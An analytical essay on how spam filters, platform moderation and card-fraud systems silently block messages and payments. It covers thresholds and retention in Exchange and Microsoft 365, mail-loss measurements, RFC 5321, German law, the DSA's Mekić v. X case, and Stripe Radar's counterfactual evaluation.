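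In this example, Exchange keeps a copy of a message that scores 6, but the sender gets no notice. At 7 the sender gets a notice but Exchange keeps no copy, and at 8 there is neither. Amavis works in the opposite order, dropping the notice at a lower score than the copy. The difference probably comes from how each program notifies the sender. Amavis sends a bounce to the sender's address, which may be fake and belong to a stranger. Exchange rejects a message by answering the system that is trying to deliver it, and that system is responsible for telling the sender. A spammer's software can ignore the answer, so no stranger gets a bounce. For a genuine message, rejection is often better than quarantine, since a copy in a quarantine mailbox is useful only if an administrator looks there.

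By default, Exchange deletes nothing silently. According to Microsoft, the deletion and quarantine thresholds are off until an administrator turns them on, so messages scoring 5 or 6 go to the junk folder and those scoring 7 or more are rejected. An administrator can set different thresholds for individual mailboxes, but these don't apply to mail that arrives through a distribution group. Someone whose mailbox is exempt from deletion can therefore still lose a message sent to their department's distribution group.

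Microsoft's *Best Practice for Setting Up and Adjusting Spam Confidence Level Thresholds*, written for the 2007 version, recommended starting with the default values, which came from the company's own mail and from early customers. It also recommended watching the reports and logs closely for a week, which is long enough to notice a badly chosen threshold but not a filter that slowly becomes outdated. In November 2016 Microsoft stopped updating the spam definitions behind these scores and warned that they would probably become less effective. A server that still uses those definitions applies the same thresholds to scores whose meaning has changed.

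### Microsoft 365: who can see a blocked message

Microsoft's current cloud service, Microsoft 365, scores suspicious mail and sorts it into categories. According to Microsoft, a score of 5 or 6 means "spam" and a score of 7 to 9 means "high confidence spam". Bulk mail, phishing (mail that tries to trick people into giving away passwords or money) and high confidence phishing have separate categories. By default, bulk mail and both kinds of spam go to the junk folder, and both kinds of phishing go to quarantine. Exchange Server therefore rejects a message scoring 7 by default, while Microsoft 365 delivers it to the recipient's junk folder.

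Microsoft lets administrators delete spam silently, but high confidence phishing always goes to quarantine, so the service always keeps a copy of the mail it considers most dangerous. By default, ordinary users can view and release their own quarantined spam, bulk mail and phishing, but only administrators can see high confidence phishing and malware. An administrator can allow users to request the release of such a message, but not to release it themselves, presumably because people who fall for a phishing message are also likely to release it.

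The University of Toledo's *Managing Your Email Quarantine* tells users that their quarantine does not display high confidence phishing or malware. The university sends them daily notifications about quarantined spam and bulk mail, from which they can release messages directly. Someone who checks these notifications carefully could still miss a genuine message that was classified as high confidence phishing or malware, because only administrators can see it. The recipient can lose such a message as completely as one that amavis has quarantined.

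The service can also act on spam and phishing after delivery, through a feature called zero-hour auto purge that is on by default. This corrects some false negatives, but a message can disappear after the recipient has seen it. In Microsoft's chat program Teams, the feature moves malicious messages to quarantine without sending quarantine notifications.

Several time limits determine how long people have to correct a filtering mistake. Microsoft keeps quarantined spam and phishing for 15 days under the default policy. New policies keep them for 30 days if an administrator creates the policy in the web portal, but 15 days if it is created with the command-line tool PowerShell. Administrators can set any period from 1 to 30 days. Quarantined malware is kept for a fixed 30 days.

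The records last longer than the messages. Microsoft purges message trace data, which record what happened to each message, after 90 days, and customers can't change this period. Its security product Defender for Office 365 also has a more detailed page about each email, which Microsoft keeps for 30 days.

If the service wrongly quarantines a job offer on March 1 under the default policy, it deletes the message on March 16, then removes the detailed page at the end of March and the trace data at the end of May. An administrator who investigates in April can find out that the message existed and went to quarantine, but can't read or release it. By June the service has no record of the message, so an applicant who hears then that the employer has hired somebody else can't find out from the service what happened.

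Administrators can search the trace data by outcome. According to Microsoft's *Message trace in the new Exchange admin center in Exchange Online*, "Quarantined" means that the service held the message, while "Filtered as spam" means that it rejected or blocked the message without quarantining it. An administrator can therefore tell from the status whether there may still be a copy to release. Microsoft's *New Message trace in Exchange admin center in Exchange Online* says that a search can reach back the full 90 days but can cover only 10 days at a time. This works well for someone who knows roughly when a message was sent, but less well for someone looking for mistakes that nobody has reported.

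### Measuring mail that disappears

An operator can search only its own logs, so finding out how often mail disappears between organizations requires an experiment. In *Addressing Email Loss with SureMail*, Agarwal, Padmanabhan and Joseph (2007) sent messages between accounts they controlled and counted those that never arrived. They had 46 accounts at 22 domains, including universities, free and paid email providers and a private corporation. A program chose the sender, recipient and text at random, drawing the texts from 1,266 business emails that had become public during the legal proceedings against the energy company Enron. About 30% of the messages carried an attachment.

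The researchers downloaded the junk folders as well as the inboxes, and counted a message as lost only if it was in neither. Of the 203,454 messages they sent in September and early October 2006, 3,648 were missing, or 1.79%. To estimate the silent losses, they subtracted all 1,216 bounce messages they received and another 363 losses between pairs of accounts that could not exchange any mail. That left 2,069 messages, or 1.02%. Two earlier runs gave 0.71% and 0.91%. At 1%, someone who sends 30 emails a day loses more than three days' worth of mail a year without being told.

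Losses varied greatly between accounts. Several accounts lost nothing, while two at Columbia University's computer science department lost about 8% of the mail sent to them. At the provider FuseMail, one account lost 20% and the other none. Someone who asked a colleague with the same provider whether mail was arriving normally could therefore have got a misleading answer.

Spam filters were the obvious explanation for the lost mail, but the researchers could test this at only one provider. Microsoft, where two of them worked, gave them access to four msn.com accounts. On two, they turned off the content filters, which judge messages by their text, and had the system tag every message those filters would have discarded. These accounts lost only about 0.4% of their mail. Had the tagged messages also been lost, the loss rate would have been about 3%, almost the same as on the two ordinary accounts.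 The content filters therefore explain nearly nine-tenths of the losses at msn.com.

The remaining 0.4% has no clear explanation. Firewalls and lists of blocked internet addresses can turn away mail before it reaches a content filter, and servers can lose mail when they fail or are overloaded. The researchers could not separate these causes from content filtering at the other domains, so the overall figure of 1.02% cannot be taken as the rate at which spam filters discarded genuine mail.

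The study's design could have raised or lowered the measured loss rate. All the accounts had written to each other before, and the researchers put them on lists of approved senders wherever they could, so a stranger's first email might have been lost more often. But they also sent each text about 160 times on average, and filters that look for mass mailings may have detected the repetition. The texts with the highest loss rates were mostly business proposals, stock details and news about Enron, but some copies of most other texts were also lost.

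Agarwal and colleagues describe two earlier measurements with different weaknesses. In the first, researchers sent messages to nonexistent addresses at 1,468 mail servers and counted the missing bounces. At 60 servers, more than 5% of the expected bounces never arrived, but a server may handle bounces differently from ordinary mail. In the second, researchers sent messages to 40 accounts over three months and found a silent loss rate of 0.69%. These messages all came from one sender and contained only a number in the subject line, so filters could easily have mistaken them for spam. Because the three methods have different flaws, their results together are good evidence that silent loss was a problem at the time. Filters and email providers have changed in the two decades since, so the results are only weak evidence for the rate today.

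The researchers also proposed SureMail, a system that notifies the recipient instead of the sender when an email goes missing. The sender's mail program sends a 64-byte notification for each email, either in the headers of another message or through a separate web service. If the notification arrives and the email doesn't, the recipient's program reports a missing message and names the sender. Spammers can't easily abuse this, because a valid notification depends on a secret that the two programs create when one person replies to the other. In tests, more than 99.9976% of the notifications sent through the web service arrived.

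Unlike a mail gateway's log, SureMail gives the recipient a reason to ask about a missing message. But the sender and recipient both have to use it, and a stranger has no shared secret with the recipient. The researchers propose that a mutual correspondent introduce them. That might work for a colleague's colleague, but it would help less when an employer writes to an applicant for the first time.

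### What the filter can learn from its mistakes

A wrongly blocked message can improve the filter only if somebody sees it and reports the mistake. Microsoft trains its filters partly on reports from administrators and users, including users of its consumer service Outlook.com. Users who release a message from quarantine can also tick a box to report that it contains no threats, but someone in a hurry may release the message without reporting the mistake. Users can also add the sender to their own list of safe senders, which helps only with that sender's future mail to their own mailbox.

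In Amavis, too, releasing a message delivers it but doesn't change the score of the next one like it. An operator who notices a pattern can correct later scores by subtracting points from a particular sender's mail. For example, *amavisd.conf* takes 3 points off security warnings from the US government's computer emergency team. Under Brown's levels, this would lower a score of 8 to 5, and the recipient would get the message without a spam mark. A message scoring 30 would drop to 27 but still be discarded with no copy kept.

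The operator would probably never learn that the second correction was needed. Reports from the quarantine can reveal mistakes among messages scoring from 6.9 to 25, but a genuine message that scored 30 is a worse mistake, and nobody can report it because the service has deleted it. Training a filter on these reports therefore leaves out its most confident errors. Someone who comes back from three weeks' leave also can't release or report a quarantined message that the service deleted after 15 days.

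To find genuine messages among the highest scores, the operator needs an audit sample, which can take a long time to collect. Suppose a gateway discards 10,000 messages a day scoring above 25. Each day for 30 days, the operator saves a random 1% of them, which gives a sample of 3,000. If none is genuine, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 discarded messages are genuine, but that could still mean about ten lost messages a day. The earlier deletion example called for a sample of about 60,000, which would take 600 days at this rate. Keeping all the discarded mail would provide that many in six days, but somebody would still have to check them.

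## When a filter must tell someone: mail standards, German law and EU platform rules

An operator can set a mail gateway to delete messages without telling anyone, but may not be allowed to. The internet's mail standard accepts silent deletion only when the operator is nearly certain that a message is bad. In Germany, silent deletion can be a crime if the recipients haven't agreed to it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers services such as social networks, requires a platform to tell users when it removes or hides their posts, except for one kind of spam.

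| | Whose knowledge matters? | When is silence allowed? | What can happen to an operator who breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail standard | The sender's | When there is very high confidence that the message is fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate | No legal penalty |
| German criminal code | The recipient's | When the recipient has agreed, or a virus threatens | Up to five years in prison |
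| DSA, Article 17 | The user who posted the content | For deceptive high-volume commercial content, and in some law enforcement cases | Action by a regulator, or a lawsuit |

### A mail server's duty to deliver or report

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), known as RFC 5321, is the current specification for how servers exchange email. It defines when responsibility for a message passes from one server to another. If the receiving server accepts a message, it must either deliver it or report the failure to the sender. It may not lose the message for a frivolous reason, such as a crash or a predictable shortage of resources. If it refuses the message, the sending server remains responsible and must report the failure itself.

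Taken literally, these rules would forbid silent deletion at any score. Klensin lets operators drop a message silently because they receive far more unwanted bulk mail than wanted mail, and the old principles may no longer be practical. But Klensin calls this "extremely dangerous" and would reserve it for when there is "very high confidence" that the message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. The concern is that people would stop trusting email if they couldn't count on a message either arriving or being returned to the sender.

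RFC 5321 doesn't define "very high confidence". It puts binding requirements in capitals, as MUST or SHOULD, but its sentence on silently dropping mail uses a lowercase "should", so that sentence is closer to advice. In the earlier example, deletion was worthwhile only if fewer than one in 20,000 deleted messages were genuine, and most people would accept that as very high confidence. A SpamAssassin score of 25 doesn't by itself justify that much confidence.

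Mail servers only have to notify the sender, so a server that refuses a message has complied even if the intended recipient never hears about it. Operators may refuse mail for any technical or operational reason that makes sense to them. Klensin warns that if too many sites do this too readily, people will no longer be able to reach everyone by email.

### Bounces that reach the wrong person

Once a server has accepted a message, it can report a failure only with a bounce, which may go to a stranger if the sender's address is fake. If a spammer sends a million messages in a stranger's name and a tenth of them bounce, the stranger receives 100,000 bounces and complaints from people who think the stranger sent the spam. Mail administrators call this kind of spam run a "Joe-job".

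Stone (2009), in *Sieve Email Filtering*, revised a widely used filtering language for this reason. The language's original "reject" command discarded a message and emailed a notification to the apparent sender, which added to the flood. Under the new command, a server must refuse the message during the connection if it can. Otherwise it sends a report to the sender, unless it has determined that the address is forged or invalid. Whenever it sends no report, it should log that fact and the reason, so that an administrator can check them later.

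Refusing a message during the connection, as Exchange does, avoids both silence and misdirected bounces because it leaves the sending server to notify its own user. Stone cautions that some misdirected bounces will remain. For example, a spammer may send a message through a legitimate server that accepts it and passes it on. When the next server refuses the message, the legitimate server has to report the failure to the forged sender address.

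Refusing a message is also difficult when it has several recipients, because the receiving server gives a single answer for all of them once it has the text. If nine employees' filters accept a message and the tenth's refuses it, the server has to accept the message and send a separate report about the tenth. An organization that lets each employee set a different threshold therefore can't always refuse mail during the connection.

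The filter also has to decide while the sending server waits. RFC 5321 sets a ten-minute limit for this last answer, and Klensin asks servers to answer quickly because a sender that gives up waiting may send the message again. A program can calculate a score in that time, but when a person reviews the quarantine the next morning, the server has already accepted the message. A reviewer who decides against delivering it then has to either bounce it or discard it without telling the sender.

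An operator can refuse a message and still keep a copy. Stone notes that some organizations are legally required to archive even the mail they reject, and that copies can be useful for later analysis. An operator can therefore notify senders by refusing high-scoring mail, and save a random sample of it for auditing.

### A successor awaiting publication

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops these standards, has spent several years revising RFC 5321. Its steering group, the IESG, has approved the new version as a full Internet Standard, with no changes meant to disrupt existing systems, according to the group's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* announcement. The group also asked the editor to publish the new version together with two companion documents. In spring 2026, the IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)* list showed the new version waiting in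 the editor's queue because of a missing reference. One companion, Klensin and Murchison's *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (2026), was still waiting for its authors' input on November 4, 2026. RFC 5321 therefore appears to remain the published standard.

The approved IETF text keeps the rule on silent dropping but extends the acceptable cases to messages that "pose a significant risk". This could loosen the rule more than it seems to. If one in ten messages of a certain kind carries malware, an operator can be very confident that each one poses a significant risk, although nine out of ten are harmless. The 2008 wording requires the operator to be confident that the message itself is fraudulent or inappropriate.

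The new text also covers deliberate deletion in its general rule on responsibility, which requires a server to protect a message against predictable losses until another system takes over or someone has "deliberately discarded" it. In a working draft, Klensin (2025) records that Dave Crocker objected to making this a strict requirement and proposed that a server could take responsibility by "judiciously deciding to discard the message", possibly with a notice to the sender. The approved version keeps both the strict requirement and the duty to report a failed delivery, so the change mainly brings the standard closer to what filters already do.

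Klensin and Murchison's companion document recommends that receiving servers return a standard code for the reason they refused a message. The sender's mail program can turn this code into an explanation in the sender's language. Stone suggests such a code for messages that a filter refuses. Without a code, a job applicant may receive only a line of technical English and not realize that the employer never got the application.

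### Suppressed mail in German law

Section 206 of the German criminal code protects the secrecy of post and telecommunications. It covers the suppression of messages entrusted to a provider, according to the wording quoted in *Rechtliche Möglichkeiten und Risiken beim Filtern von Spam*, a presentation by the lawyer Stücke on the legal risks of spam filtering. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, according to a legal case study on brainguide. A separate offence of unlawfully deleting or suppressing data carries up to two years.

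The law was not written for spam filters, but some commentators saw the problem before any court did. In September 2004, Linux-Magazin (2004) asked whether email providers already risked jail. It argued that anyone who provides email to others must respect telecommunications secrecy, and that a provider who filters out an email and throws it away suppresses it.

On January 10, 2005, the higher regional court in Karlsruhe ruled that the head of a university can commit an offence by ordering certain people's emails to be filtered out. The case concerned a university whose management had given such an order. *CyLaw-Report IV* (Schmid, 2008) describes the ruling as apparently the first on email filtering. The court was interpreting the law, not giving a verdict after a trial.

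Consent was central to the decision. According to *Heimliches Spam-Filtern kann illegal sein* (2005), from the German computer magazine c't, an operator violates the secrecy of telecommunications by deliberately suppressing unwelcome senders' messages when the recipients neither know nor agree. This applies to internet providers, companies, universities and other public institutions that run mail systems. The magazine concluded that secret spam filtering could also be illegal. The university had chosen messages by the people involved, not by a score, so the decision is stronger authority against blocking particular people than against ordinary spam filtering. However, when a spam filter deletes an email, a recipient who never agreed to the filter loses it just the same.

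The German rule and the mail standard can therefore lead to opposite results. Suppose a university's filter deletes only messages that are 99.999% likely to be spam, but the university has never told its staff about it. The university has the very high confidence that Klensin asks for, but not the recipients' consent. If a professor instead chooses to turn on a crude filter that deletes everything scoring above 5, the university has the professor's consent, although many of the deleted messages may be genuine.

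Consent can make silent deletion lawful, but mistakes remain just as hard to discover. Delivering suspected spam to a folder is safer for both sides, because the professor can look for missing mail and the university can argue that it has suppressed nothing. An employer's legal risk depends partly on whether it lets staff use their work accounts privately. The brainguide case study treats filtering before delivery as a possible crime if private use is allowed.

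Accounts from the time also mention an exception for an imminent threat from viruses. In the comments under Techdirt's *Did A German Court Just Outlaw Spam Blocking?* (2005), one reader asked whether every message was technically such a threat. A reading that broad would permit almost any filter. The phrase "significant risk" in the revised mail standard could raise the same difficulty.

Refusing a message during the connection may also reduce the legal risk, since the offence concerns messages that someone has entrusted to the provider. An operator can argue that a refused message was never entrusted to it. The argument is strongest if the server refuses before it receives the text, for example because of the sender's network address. It is weaker for a filter that scores the wording, which has to receive the whole message first. RFC 5321 leaves responsibility with the sending server in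 both cases, but a technical standard doesn't determine what "entrusted" means in criminal law.

### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The DSA applies to online services of all sizes, but it sets stricter rules for platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission supervises these largest services, and national authorities supervise the rest (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms, and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines.

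Article 17 requires a hosting service to give affected users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The rule covers removed posts, suspended accounts, blocked payments and posts that stay online with reduced visibility. Users often call reduced visibility shadow banning, because they can still see their own posts and may not notice that others can't find them.

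The statement must describe the restriction and, where appropriate, how long it lasts. It must also give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the service relied on, and whether software detected the content or helped make the decision. It must explain how the user can challenge the decision through an internal complaint, an out-of-court body or a lawsuit. Few spam filters give a sender this much information, even when they openly refuse a message.

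Under Article 24(5), platforms also send these statements to a public database run by the Commission. Each statement must disclose any use of automation, so outsiders can use the database to study how much of a platform's moderation is automatic. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that officials met the largest platforms and search engines on December 2, 2026, to discuss the database and the companies' transparency reports.

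Unlike a mail gateway's log, which only the operator can search, a public database of this kind is open to outsiders. But the platforms write the entries themselves, and their stated reasons for restricting posts don't establish that the restrictions were right. Estimating the false positive rate would require auditing a sample of the posts. The database also can't show false negatives, because platforms make no statements about posts they leave alone. Nor does a platform have any reason to report an action it doesn't consider a restriction.

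### A restriction that X did not disclose

X took this position in a case brought by Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with more than 20,000 followers. In October 2023, Mekić shared criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. X's automated system for detecting such material flagged the post and restricted the whole account. The account stopped appearing in search suggestions, its posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow Mekić no longer saw them in their timelines.

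X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction. Mekić learned of it from other users on October 13 and wrote to the company that day and again two days later. X replied automatically that a specialist would look at the request and might respond "in select cases". X said it emailed a general description of its detection system in November, but it couldn't prove that the email had arrived. On January 12, 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a temporary restriction. X had since found that the post broke no rules and had lifted the restriction.

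The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected X's argument that Article 17 didn't apply because X had restricted an account rather than a particular post. Hiding an account also hides every post in it. The court found that none of X's three messages met the requirements. The first didn't disclose the restriction, and the January letter still didn't explain how to challenge it. X also argued that notifying users would be disproportionate at its scale, but it offered no evidence, and the court expected more effort from larger platforms.

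But the consequences were small. The court found in its reasoning that X had breached Article 17, but it refused to formally declare a violation or order X to provide a statement, because Mekić already knew X's reason by then and had claimed no harm from the missing notice. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, writes instead that the court declared a violation. The court declared that X had broken its contract and awarded Mekić $1.87, about six days of the monthly subscription. X also had to pay €162.43 in costs and provide a proper contact point, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

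If other courts follow this reasoning, a platform can stay silent, explain itself only to the few users who sue, and then avoid an order to explain because it has already done so. Larger damages would weaken the incentive to stay silent. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) cites a Belgian decision that awarded a member of the European Parliament more than €27,000 for visibility restrictions that Meta had wrongly imposed and not disclosed. The Belgian court relied on the rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the events took place before the DSA applied.

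Mekić also brought a GDPR case against X. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the factors behind the automated decision and to provide information about reputation scores, labels and an internal system called Guano. Guano tracks all the monitoring actions X takes on an account. X therefore had a log it could have used to answer the first complaint, but Mekić needed a court order, backed by a penalty of €4,000 a day, to learn what was in it.

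Mekić could confirm the restriction by asking other people to search for the account. Leerssen points out that it is much harder to prove that a platform is recommending posts to fewer people, since the number of readers varies anyway. Users who suspect this may depend on regulators, auditors or researchers with access to the platform's data.

### What a notice gives away

Operators stay silent mainly because notices cost money and can help spammers. Leerssen takes both concerns seriously in principle, since platforms moderate an enormous number of posts and detailed explanations may help criminals avoid detection. But Leerssen considers the danger of too much transparency mostly theoretical at present, because the large platforms often fail to provide even the notices the law requires. If the burden became excessive, courts could exempt the least important restrictions or interpret the spam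 exception more broadly.

Whether a notice is worth its cost depends on how often the filter is wrong and what the notice achieves. In the earlier company example, a lost genuine message costs $200. Suppose a notice costs one cent to send, and one in ten senders of genuine messages who receive one gets through another way. A notice about a genuine message then saves $20 on average, so sending notices is worthwhile if at least one in 2,000 blocked messages is genuine. If each notice about real spam also wastes ten cents' worth of a stranger's time, the break-even rate rises to about one in 180. For email, refusing the message during the connection removes most of this extra cost. A social network avoids it because it can show the notice to the account that posted the content.

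Appeals take more work, since a person may have to read them. Spammers can also submit them in bulk, so a platform may need to limit how many each account can make. The DSA still requires easily accessible complaint systems. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's commitments to provide them to Facebook and Instagram users.

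The evasion argument is stronger for some kinds of information than others. A spammer learns from a refusal that a message failed, and may learn from an acceptance that an address exists. But spammers can find out much of this anyway by sending test messages to accounts opened for the purpose, much as Agarwal and colleagues did to measure lost mail. Honest senders have no reason to run such tests, so silence often hides more from wrongly filtered senders than from spammers. Silence still slows spammers down, because opening and checking accounts takes longer than reading thousands of automatic refusals.

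A notice doesn't have to reveal how the filter works. In one of Stone's examples, the server tells the sender that the filter considers the message spam and gives a telephone number, but doesn't disclose the score or which words raised it. Stone also lets a server return a temporary error at first to delay disclosing the reason. X could likewise have told Mekić which post it had flagged, what it suspected, how it had restricted the account and where to complain, while revealing little about how its system recognizes abuse material. The operator can log the score and the rules for the person handling the complaint.

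This compromise doesn't remove the conflict entirely. Article 17 requires explanations to be as specific as reasonably possible, and the GDPR order against X covered the factors in the automated decision. Someone trying to show that a filter is wrong systematically, not just about one post, may need the same details that would help a spammer. An auditor or regulator could examine those details in confidence, but the user would then have to trust the result.

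The DSA's spam exception has another weakness, because the platform has to classify content before it knows whether it owes the user a notice. If its filter mistakes a small shop's genuine offer for deceptive bulk advertising, the platform sends no notice, even though the exception doesn't apply. The public database will presumably have no entry either. Measuring how often this happens would require auditing a sample of the posts the platform treated as exempt.

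## Card payments: blocking, reviewing and testing the blocks

An online shop loses a sale if it refuses a genuine card payment, and usually loses both the goods and the money if it accepts a stolen card. Payment companies therefore score payments before asking the customer's bank to approve them. Stripe, which handles payments for online businesses, uses a program called Radar to do this. A shopper notices a refused payment at once, unlike someone whose email a filter has deleted. But once Radar blocks a payment, neither the shop nor Stripe can see whether it would have been fraudulent. To estimate how often its blocks are wrong, a payment company can let through a small random share of suspicious payments and check whether they turn out to be fraudulent.

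### How Radar sorts payments

Radar scores card payments from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 to 74 means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Radar lets elevated-risk payments through and blocks high-risk ones. Stripe's *How we built it*, from around 2023, reports that Radar decides in under 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part.

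A seller's plan determines whether there is a review band. Stripe's *How Radar works* lists four plans, and only Plus and Pro include risk scores, manual review of payments, and an extra identity check that Radar can request when the risk is moderate. On the other two plans, a payment that would score 70 normally goes through without review.

Stripe is replacing the rule that blocks payments at a risk score of 75. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, sellers should instead choose a setting that favors protection, revenue or a balance of the two. Separate models predict different outcomes, such as whether the cardholder will dispute the payment, and Radar chooses the thresholds. A seller who selects one of these settings can't turn the old rule back on, but can still set a threshold for likely disputes and test it on past payments. On the Pro plan, Radar also blocks more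 payments while it detects an attack on the seller, so whether a payment goes through can depend on when it is made.

Stripe describes the older score as the probability of a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning from the card issuer. If a score of 75 meant a 75% probability, the cost formula would set the blocking threshold there only if refusing a good payment cost three times as much as accepting a fraudulent one. For most shops, fraud probably costs more than a refusal, because they lose the goods and often pay a dispute fee, while a refusal loses them the profit on one sale and perhaps a customer. Either the score is not a calibrated probability, or the default threshold blocks fewer payments than these costs would justify.

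### Reviewing a payment that has already gone through

A payment in Radar's review queue has usually gone through already, unlike quarantined mail. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, the reviewer can approve it, refund it, or refund it and report it as fraud. Reporting it also adds the card and the customer's email address to the seller's block lists. A shop that sells cameras can wait for the review before shipping, but one that sells downloads may be unable to get the file back. Sellers who want to review a payment before collecting it can reserve the money on the card.

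Radar can also recommend refunds, using what Stripe learns from other transactions in the hours after a payment. Each confidence level corresponds to a probability of a dispute or a fraud warning, from 15% at the lowest to 72% at the highest. At the second-highest level the probability is 60%, so a seller who refunds 100 of these payments should expect that about 40 would have led to neither a dispute nor a fraud warning.

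### An identity check as a middle option

A seller can use Radar to request 3D Secure for a doubtful payment instead of simply accepting or blocking it. In this check, the bank that issued the card confirms the shopper's identity. The bank often does this in the background, as Stripe's *Authenticate with 3D Secure* explains, but it may ask the shopper to confirm the payment. If the check succeeds, the bank usually becomes liable for fraud, according to Stripe's *Liability shift with frictionless flow for 3D Secure v2 (3DS2)*.

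The main drawback of this check is that some shoppers give up. Stripe's *Boost conversion with authentication optimisations* reports that 20% of challenges are abandoned. If genuine shoppers give up at that rate, challenging 1,000 of them saves 800 sales if Radar would otherwise have blocked them, but loses 200 if it would have accepted them. The check is therefore a good substitute for many blocks but an expensive precaution for payments that are probably fine. The rate for genuine shoppers may be lower than 20%, since some of those who give up are presumably thieves.

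When a customer doesn't complete a check, the seller can't easily tell whether that customer was a fraudster or genuine. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* says that a low completion rate may mean the check is stopping mostly fraudsters, but advises sellers to consider investigating whether genuine customers are giving up because of the extra step.

### What the seller and the shopper learn

Stripe stores an outcome for each payment. The following examples come from its documentation, apart from the last row, which shows what the shopper would normally see:

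| | Score of 23 | Score of 68 | Score of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Normal | Elevated | Highest |
| Network status | Approved | Approved | Not sent to network |
| Outcome | Authorized | Manual review | Blocked |
| Message to the seller | The charge went through | The charge is in the review queue | "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky" |
| What the shopper sees | A successful payment | A successful payment | A generic decline |

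Stripe instructs sellers to show shoppers only a generic decline for suspected fraud, stolen cards and cards on the seller's block list. It advises customers who get a generic decline to contact their card issuer. But if the payment was "not sent to network", Stripe never asked the issuer to approve it, so the issuer probably can't explain the refusal. According to Stripe's *Declines*, some customers may see the amount on their statement for a few days, although Stripe has not charged them.

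The shopper learns that the payment failed, but Stripe doesn't tell them why, even though they are best placed to say whether it was genuine. As with spam filters, withholding the reason makes it harder for thieves to learn what the system detects. The shopper can still use another card or go to another shop, in which case the first shop loses the sale.

If the customer complains and the seller recognizes the payment as legitimate, the seller can add the customer to an allow list. This doesn't retry the payment, but it prevents similar blocks in future. Without this correction, one wrong block can contribute to another. Stripe's *Supported attributes* includes counts of earlier blocks by card, email address and home address, which sellers can use in their own rules. A rule against customers with two recent blocks would also apply to someone whom Radar had wrongly blocked twice.

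The stored outcome may not be enough to reconstruct the decision. Stripe's examples include the score but not the threshold in force at the time. A separate log shows who changed the seller's rules and what the rules were before and after, but it covers only the past 180 days.

### Why blocked payments distort the next model

Stripe said around 2023 that Radar wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that about one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. In a million payments, that would be about 1,000 wrongful blocks and 1,000 frauds. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. A filter that blocks very few legitimate payments can therefore still be wrong about a large share of the payments it blocks.

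Stripe can't get these error rates from complaints. It also can't get them from cardholders' disputes, the usual evidence of fraud, because a payment that Radar has blocked never becomes a charge to dispute. Manapat's 2018 talk on Stripe's methods, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, shows how this missing evidence also damages later models. In the talk's example, Stripe trains a model on payments from January to September 2013, tests it on October's payments, and starts blocking scores above 50 at the end of December. It leaves out November and December because cardholders may take two months to notice and dispute a fraud.

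A year later, Stripe repeats the procedure with new data, and the new model performs much worse in both testing and use. The first model has been blocking the frauds it detects, so the new data consist largely of legitimate payments and the frauds it missed. Manapat says changes in criminals' methods don't explain such a large drop. In the abstract of a 2015 talk with the same title, Manapat warns that a model trained on data filtered this way will be biased toward detecting the frauds the old model missed. If it replaces the old model, it may let through obvious frauds that were rare in its training data.

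Human review can hide outcomes too. When a reviewer refunds a suspicious payment, the cardholder has little reason to dispute it, so the seller may never learn whether the refund was necessary. If the reviewer also reports the payment as fraud, Stripe's models can learn from an unconfirmed suspicion.

### Letting some would-be blocks through

As a remedy, Manapat describes letting through some of the payments that the model would block. Suppose a payment company would block 100,000 payments in a month. It lets through a random 1% of them, or 1,000 payments, and waits for disputes. If 400 prove legitimate and 600 fraudulent, then about 40,000 of the 100,000 were legitimate, because each payment in the sample represents 100. The 95% confidence interval is about 37,000 to 43,000.

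The company can also estimate what share of fraud its model catches. If the model identified 60,000 frauds and disputes reveal another 10,000 among the payments that scored below the threshold, the model caught 60,000 of about 70,000, or 86%. Cardholders report many of the missed frauds, whereas a bank looking for money laundering has to investigate a sample of transactions that raised no alert to find cases it missed.

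Letting the same share through at every score is wasteful. A payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraudulent, so the company learns little by accepting it. Manapat's improved version lets payments through more often just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very rarely at the top of the scale. This makes the sample unrepresentative, so the company has to weight each payment by one divided by its chance of getting through.

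In the following version of the example, the company still lets 1,000 payments through:

| Score | Would-be blocks | Chance of getting through | Let through | Legitimate | Weight | Estimated wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 40,000 | 1 in 50 | 800 | 560 | 50 | 28,000 |
| Higher | 60,000 | 1 in 300 | 200 | 40 | 300 | 12,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,000 | 600 | | 40,000 |

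Without the weights, the company would see that 600 of the 1,000 were legitimate and wrongly conclude that 60,000 of its would-be blocks were mistakes. It therefore has to record each payment's chance of getting through when it makes the decision. Manapat's log also includes the score, what the model would have done and what the system did. Engineers can use the log to test any number of new models and thresholds, and they can train the next model on the weighted payments.

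### What the test costs

Suppose a fraud costs $100 and a wrongly refused payment costs $50. The company should then block a payment when the chance of fraud exceeds one in three. On average, 60% of the payments its filter would block are fraudulent, which is well above that level. But of the 40,000 payments a month that fall just above the filter's current threshold, only 30% are fraudulent. Accepting these payments instead of blocking them would save an average of $5 per payment, or $200,000 a month.

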